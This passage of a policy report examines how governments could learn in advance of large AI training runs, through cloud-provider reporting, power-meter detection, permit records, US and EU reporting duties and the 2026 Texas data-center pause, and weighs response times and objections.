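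Companies sometimes volunteer part of this information. The passage that Willison quotes from SpaceX's prospectus names a model, Grok 5, and the site where SpaceX was training it. Few public documents come closer to giving advance notice of a training run, but this run had already begun, and the passage doesn't give its size or end date.

Cloud providers know about large rentals before the customer starts using the chips, so they could report these bookings in advance. Relatively few companies would have to report, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A report would give the customer's name and the number of chips but might not show what the chips were for. Anthropic's booking at Colossus 1, for example, would have looked much the same if the company had intended to train a model there.

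Once the customer is using the chips, the provider can learn more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could distinguish large-scale training from inference and measure how much computation a customer has used. They could do this with the billing records and basic technical data they already collect, without reading the customer's code. With current methods, they could not check more detailed properties, such as what data a model is learning from. The paper acknowledges that researchers still need to make the classification hard to evade. Some companies, such as Google, are both cloud providers and developers. The paper would apply the same duties to computing power that a company supplies to itself, but in that case the provider and the customer have the same interests.

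A government that doesn't want to depend on the company could measure the site's electricity use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). In ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and power consumption rises and falls with this cycle about once a second. Inference also causes fluctuations, but they have no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive irregularly.

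The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips heat up or connections slow down, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. With moderate drift, such a test found only 23% of the simulated runs. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. Given five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of runs that operators did not try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a meter that records only hourly consumption would be useless for this method.

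At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a site that only ran inference would cause about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a whole day, which reduced false alarms to about one in a thousand days of monitoring.

They then tested eight ways of hiding a run. Seven failed almost completely. The eighth varied the amount of work in each cycle so much that the rhythm became hard to follow. The best version of this method concealed training in 73% of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of those runs. In an experiment with a very small language model, the method also needed 93% more computation to get the same result. If that also held for large models, a concealed run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 42,000 H100e instead of 22,000.

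Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tested the detector on real data from a large site. They based their model of training on published measurements, but they had to design the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real power records. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the detector will raise more false alarms. Some legitimate work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may have a rhythm like that of training. Developers could also use training methods in which the chips don't wait for one another, which the detector is not designed to find.

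The batteries that some developers already use to steady their power supply could be the most serious obstacle. A battery between the chips and the meter can make a site appear to draw constant power. The inspector would then need a meter on the battery or closer to the chips, which requires more cooperation from the company.

Metering would be most useful at sites whose owners say they serve users and do no training, because an alarm there would be a reason to ask questions. At Colossus 2, an alarm would only confirm what SpaceX has already told investors. Officials could not learn from the meter which model was in training or how much computation the run would use.

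It also can't detect a run before it starts. An alarm on the first day would still leave some time before the model was finished. At the first Colossus 2 cluster, repeating Grok 4's training run would take five to ten weeks, depending on the numerical precision. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take one or two weeks.

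## What governments can do in the time available

A power meter that detects a training run on its first day may leave officials a week or two before the model is finished. Land clearing for a new campus can be visible more than a year before the first building opens. Whether either warning is enough depends on how long the government takes to respond, which ranges from days to several years. Governments respond much faster if officials already have legal authority when they learn of a site.

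### How long each measure takes

Officials can ask for information fairly quickly. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), signed on October 30, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. The department sent them a mandatory survey 88 days later, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). In Texas, the governor ordered an audit of data-center projects on August 3, 2026, and responses had come in for 93% of them by November 5. ERCOT, the grid operator, planned to finish the audit by December 10, a little over four months after the order.

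An evaluation of a finished model can take about a month if testers are ready and the company cooperates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework under which developers give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. On paper, that is three months from signature to completed evaluation. Testers can't start evaluating a model until it exists, but knowing about a data center while it is being built gives them time to prepare.

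Setting up a testing body takes longer. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. The taskforce started with £100 million. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have.

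Governments usually need an existing law before they can issue rules or attach conditions to permits. Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and the state's utility commission adopted its rule on large grid connections 15 months later, in September 2026.

New laws take the longest. California's legislature began work on a bill for the largest AI models in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, 23 months after work on the first bill began. In the EU, negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, in December 2023, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them 32 months later, in August 2026. The Commission had proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but that proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so December 2023 is a fairer starting point for measuring the response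 time.

The table compares these response times with the warning at two sites. The warning was 16 months from land clearing for the first building at Abilene, and just under 8 months for the first cluster at Colossus 2.

| Measure | Dated case | Response time (months) | Usable notice at Abilene | Usable notice at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to approvals | Texas governor's order, 2026 | Under 1 | 15–16 | 7–8 |
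| Questions under a standing duty | 30-day deadline in Commerce's proposed rule | 1 | 15 | 7 |
| Evaluation under a new voluntary framework | Timetable of Executive Order 14409 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| One-off information request | Texas audit | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| New testing body | British taskforce and institute | 13 | 3 | −5 |
| Connection or permit conditions | Texas rule under Senate Bill 6 | 15 | 1 | −7 |
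| State law | California, including the vetoed bill | 23 | −7 | −15 |
| EU law | AI Act, from agreement on the threshold | 32 | −16 | −24 |

The first four measures fit within six months. A testing body, connection conditions, and a state law that passes on the first or second attempt fit within two years. The EU's rules on general-purpose models fit within four years only if counted from the December 2023 agreement. The whole AI Act takes more than four years, counted from the Commission's proposal.

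The usable notice in the table is probably too high, because it assumes that officials recognise an AI site when workers clear the land. But it covers only the time until the site opens. Governments have longer for measures aimed at the finished model, since repeating Grok 4's training run in the first Abilene building would have taken another five months. When Anthropic leased Colossus 1, the public had at most 26 days' notice, which is too short even for a 30-day deadline to answer questions.

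Governments would therefore have to start the slow measures before they know of a particular site, when they have only notice of capacity, such as memory makers' investment plans or the announcement of a new fab. But a law can create a power that officials can use quickly later. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and one of them was still rewriting it in late November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, they will have to introduce it again.

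A measure also has to stay in force until the site opens. Executive Order 14110 was in force when workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, eight months before the first building started running. Export rules have also been short-lived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the end of a rule on worldwide chip sales two days before companies had to comply with it. The Trump administration sent its own draft rule for review on February 26, 2026, according to Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026). It withdrew the draft about two weeks later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

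### The American reporting duties

Executive Order 14110 came closest to requiring all three kinds of notice. It required developers of powerful models to report ongoing and planned training, so the government could learn of a training run before it began. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

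In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule to replace its one-off survey. It would have applied to any training run above 10^26 operations and to any cluster that had fast enough internal connections and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At 8-bit precision, the cluster threshold is about 50,000 H100e, or less than half of one Abilene building. A developer can complete a 10^26 run in 90 days with 22,000 H100e, so the cluster threshold alone would have missed some of the runs the government wanted to know about.

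Companies would have reported every quarter on what they planned for the next six months. A run planned well ahead would have first appeared in a report three to six months before it started, depending on where the start date fell between two reporting dates. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

A company could have finished a training run planned at short notice before having to report it. If it had decided on July 20 to start a run on August 1, its next report would have been due on October 15. The first cluster at Colossus 2 can complete 10^26 operations in one or two weeks, so the report could have come two months after the run ended. Requiring companies to report a run before starting it would have closed this gap.

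The rule would have worked better for the cluster itself. xAI would have had to report it in April or July 2025, depending on its schedule at the time, roughly three to six months before the cluster opened. The Memphis utility published a document about xAI's power requests in May, so officials might not have learned of the site much earlier than a careful reader of public records. But they would have learned its computing power from the owner.

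The department never put the rule into effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as not finalized. The order behind it lasted less than 15 months, and the department took more than ten of those months to propose the rule.

The order also covered rented computing power, but only when the customer was foreign. In U.S. *House Document 118-75*, the president explained that American cloud companies would have to keep records on foreign customers and report some of their activity, including the training of large models. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the record-keeping to domestic customers. Without that extension, the requirements would not have covered Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, because both parties are American.

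American states have concentrated on what developers do with finished models. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and puts its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a model before its release, but not to the training run that produced it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

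A Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold would have required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version now being prepared would let stricter state laws stand.

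### The European duties

The EU AI Act contains the most important notification duty now in force. A company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will, whichever comes first. According to an explanatory recital in the Act, developers can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, because they plan training and allocate computing power in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins.

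Under the recital, the allocation of chips is in effect evidence of a coming run, and the company has that evidence before anyone else. How much notice the Commission gets depends on when the company "knows". If that is the day it reserves the chips, the notification could arrive weeks or months before training. A company that waited until the model had passed 10^25 FLOP could finish a much larger run within the two weeks allowed for notification, since the first Colossus 2 cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a day.

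The duty to notify the European Commission also depends on the company's plans for the European market. A developer that trains a model only for its own use in the United States might never have to do so, however large the training run.

The EU requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their energy use, water use and other figures every year. The threshold is low enough to include every site that matters for frontier training, along with many other sites. But the reports cover the previous calendar year, so a data center that opened in June 2026 would first report in May 2027. By then it could have completed several training runs. The public sees only totals, and the reports don't show which sites do AI work.

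| Duty | Threshold | When the government is notified | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^20 operations a second for a cluster | Before or during training | Ended in January 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule | The same | Usually before, but possibly after a short run | Never finalized |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Before or during training, or just after a very short run | In force |
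| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts of IT power | After the site opens, without mention of runs | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | After training | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | After training | Starts in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber abilities | After training, before wider release | Voluntary |

### Who holds the records now

Most of the evidence about new sites is already in government files, but the files are in different offices.

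| Holder | Main records | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counties and cities | Deeds, zoning decisions, tax agreements, building plans | The company that will use the chips |
| Utilities and grid operators | Location, requested power, planned switch-on dates | Type of chip, proof that the project is serious |
| Environmental regulators | Numbers and sizes of turbines and generators | Equipment installed without a permit |
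| Securities regulators | Spending, leases and large customers of listed companies | Private companies, details too small to matter to investors |
| Commerce Department | Export licences, with buyers and numbers of chips | Chips sold within the United States |

The export licences are unusually detailed. In November 2026 the chair of a House committee released records showing approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped as of May. An official with these records could have known of a large possible purchase months before any chip shipped, although a licence doesn't oblige the buyer to take delivery.

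To catch smugglers, the department has also issued guidance asking sellers to watch for buyers whose data centers are inadequate for the chips they order, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI diffusion rule*. If officials compared honest buyers' orders with their data centers in the same way, they would learn where the chips are going. Nobody applies for a licence for sales inside the United States, so the department would need a new source of information, such as mandatory reports from Nvidia on large deliveries.

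To combine these records, officials would first have to work out which ones belong to the same project. Project Jupiter's air permits and gas contract, for example, are in different companies' names. A computer can match addresses and map coordinates, but a pipeline contract may have neither. Texas has asked each project for its owners and "controlling interests", which would help officials connect subsidiaries to a parent company. They would still need the tenant's name, because the building's owner may have no part in training.

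State borders also make it harder to estimate when a data center will open. For Colossus 2, the request for grid power was on file in Memphis and the turbine records were in Mississippi, so officials would have needed both.

Officials may also lack permission to share the information they have. The Defense Production Act, which Commerce used for its survey, prohibits disclosure of company information unless the president finds that keeping it secret would harm national defense. A joint system would need a law or agreements on who may see which records. It would also need staff to update the records, since a power request may be wrong within months.

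Such a system would give governments better notice of capacity and sites, but not of training runs. The options that Sastry and colleagues list include an international registry of AI chips, which would show where chips are, and mandatory reports of training compute from developers and cloud providers, which would show how the chips are being used.

### The Texas pause

Officials can get much more information from developers when they control something the developers need, as Texas has shown. The state's utility commission asked 377 data-center companies about their water and power use, and only 28 (about 7%) replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. After Governor Greg Abbott made a grid connection depend on the answers, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (KEDT, 2026) reports that the response rate rose to 95%. The two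 surveys covered different lists and asked different questions, but so large an increase is hard to explain without the threat of being refused a connection.

Abbott's order of August 3 stopped ERCOT from approving connections for new data centers until the audit was complete. It applied to data centers of every type and size in ERCOT's queue, which held more than 1,800 projects in total. He cited grid reliability, electricity prices, water supplies and the effect on local communities. Electricity demand in the state had reached a record 91 GW less than two weeks earlier, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026), and the queue totaled more than five times that amount.

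*Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) reports that the audit covered each project's financing, power, water, community impact and ownership. None of these categories concerns which AI models a company will train. A future order could add a question about this, but officials would need the legal authority to refuse power because of the answer. A grid operator's job is to keep the power supply reliable, and a developer could argue in court that a model's risks have nothing to do with that.

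In September, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners then noticed the state was still approving some construction permits for data centers. The environmental agency suspended those permits, shut down its automatic filing system and made applicants submit paper forms. A governor can order a halt to approvals in a day, but the agency took weeks to find all the places where it was still granting them.

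The pause had little effect on sites that were already far along. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's campus at Abilene grew from four running buildings to eight between August and November. Projects that generate all their own power without connecting to ERCOT's grid may also be exempt, and those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's territory are exempt, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The exemption gives developers another reason to build gas plants, which often open sooner and give grid officials less information about planned projects. If many developers did so, the pause would reduce the warning Texas gets in the future.

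The Texas governor's data center audit also led ERCOT, the grid operator, to postpone its first batch study, and officials warned that the pause could affect their long-term demand forecast, as Walton (2026) reports in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*. The state was collecting better information about each project but delaying the study of when those projects could connect.

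Withholding power approval is therefore quick but imprecise. It works best on a large new site that needs the grid and hasn't yet signed its agreements. New York has also used approvals this way, halting data-center projects for a year from July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Neither state can use approvals to stop a training run on chips that already have power.

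Whether Texas pauses data center permits again depends on politics. Abbott lost the November 3 election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new laws. Meanwhile, the environmental agency has resumed reviewing permits and has apparently already approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

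### Objections to collecting and using the data

Governments that act on construction data will act on many projects that never open. SynMax considered only about a third of the American projects once announced for 2026 likely to open that year. This matters a great deal for a disruptive measure such as a halt to approvals, which delays honest developers along with speculators, but much less for a request for information. Commerce estimated that its reporting rule would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year and that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. A sensible government would request information on weak evidence and keep disruptive measures for sites with equipment orders, a signed grid agreement or a roof.

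Companies also fear for their secrets and the security of their sites. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy use, water use, noise levels and coordinates, and only six had agreed by December 3. ERCOT thought the coordinates might be the problem and offered to publish only the county. Security is a weak reason to keep the locations of the largest sites secret, since Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of them and an attacker would learn little more from a state list. Secrecy is more justified for smaller sites, and for chip deliveries and training schedules, which competitors can't learn from photographs.

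Confidentiality, the usual safeguard, has limits. Commerce promised to keep the information confidential, and ERCOT won't name projects if the companies behind them refuse publication. But a committee chair in Congress made the export licences public, and the Congressional Research Service warns that storing many details about AI models in federal systems could attract attackers. A warning system doesn't need most of those details. It could start with each site's location, owner, tenant, power and opening date, and officials could ask for more when a site is close to opening.

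Confidentiality agreements between developers and local governments are harder to defend. Developers often ask county officials to sign one before revealing who is behind a project. They may have good commercial reasons, since landowners could raise prices if they knew the buyer was a giant technology company. But residents may then learn the name only after the county has approved the land use and tax breaks. Some Texas lawmakers have proposed making all agreements between data centers and municipalities public. If that goes too far, a law could let local governments withhold the name from the public for a limited time but require them to tell a state office immediately.

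Strict disclosure rules in one place could also drive builders elsewhere. xAI put its turbines in Mississippi after permits slowed in Tennessee, and Chinese companies rent roughly a million H100e abroad. Heim and colleagues accept that oversight of cloud providers will work only if many countries adopt it, because AI companies could otherwise move their work to places with weaker rules. In November 2026 Commerce issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centers. A federal disclosure duty would remove the advantage of moving to another state, but federal policy has mostly favoured faster construction, as in the July 2025 order "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

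A state could offer developers a quick permit decision in return for the name of the tenant and a reliable opening date. Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 similarly uses tax breaks as an incentive. It would require data centers to disclose their energy and water use, and give tax benefits only to those that meet efficiency standards. Such incentives would work poorly on companies that value secrecy more than money or speed, and those may be the companies a government most wants to know about.

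The most serious objection is that construction data could distract officials from what models can do. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the Commerce Department's use of computing thresholds. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using computing power to govern AI, list specialised models that need little of it among the limits of their approach. Executive Order 14409 instead selects models by testing their cyber abilities. An office that spent its whole budget on tracking construction would have no staff to run those tests.

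Officials can test a model only once it exists, however, and by then the developer may already be using it internally. A government that knows when a large site will open can hire testers and agree on access beforehand, so that the 30 days go to testing rather than preparation. Watching the largest sites costs little compared with running a testing body, and outsiders already do much of the monitoring. If the budget covers only one, the government should fund the testers, because they can also examine a dangerous model that came from an old data center.
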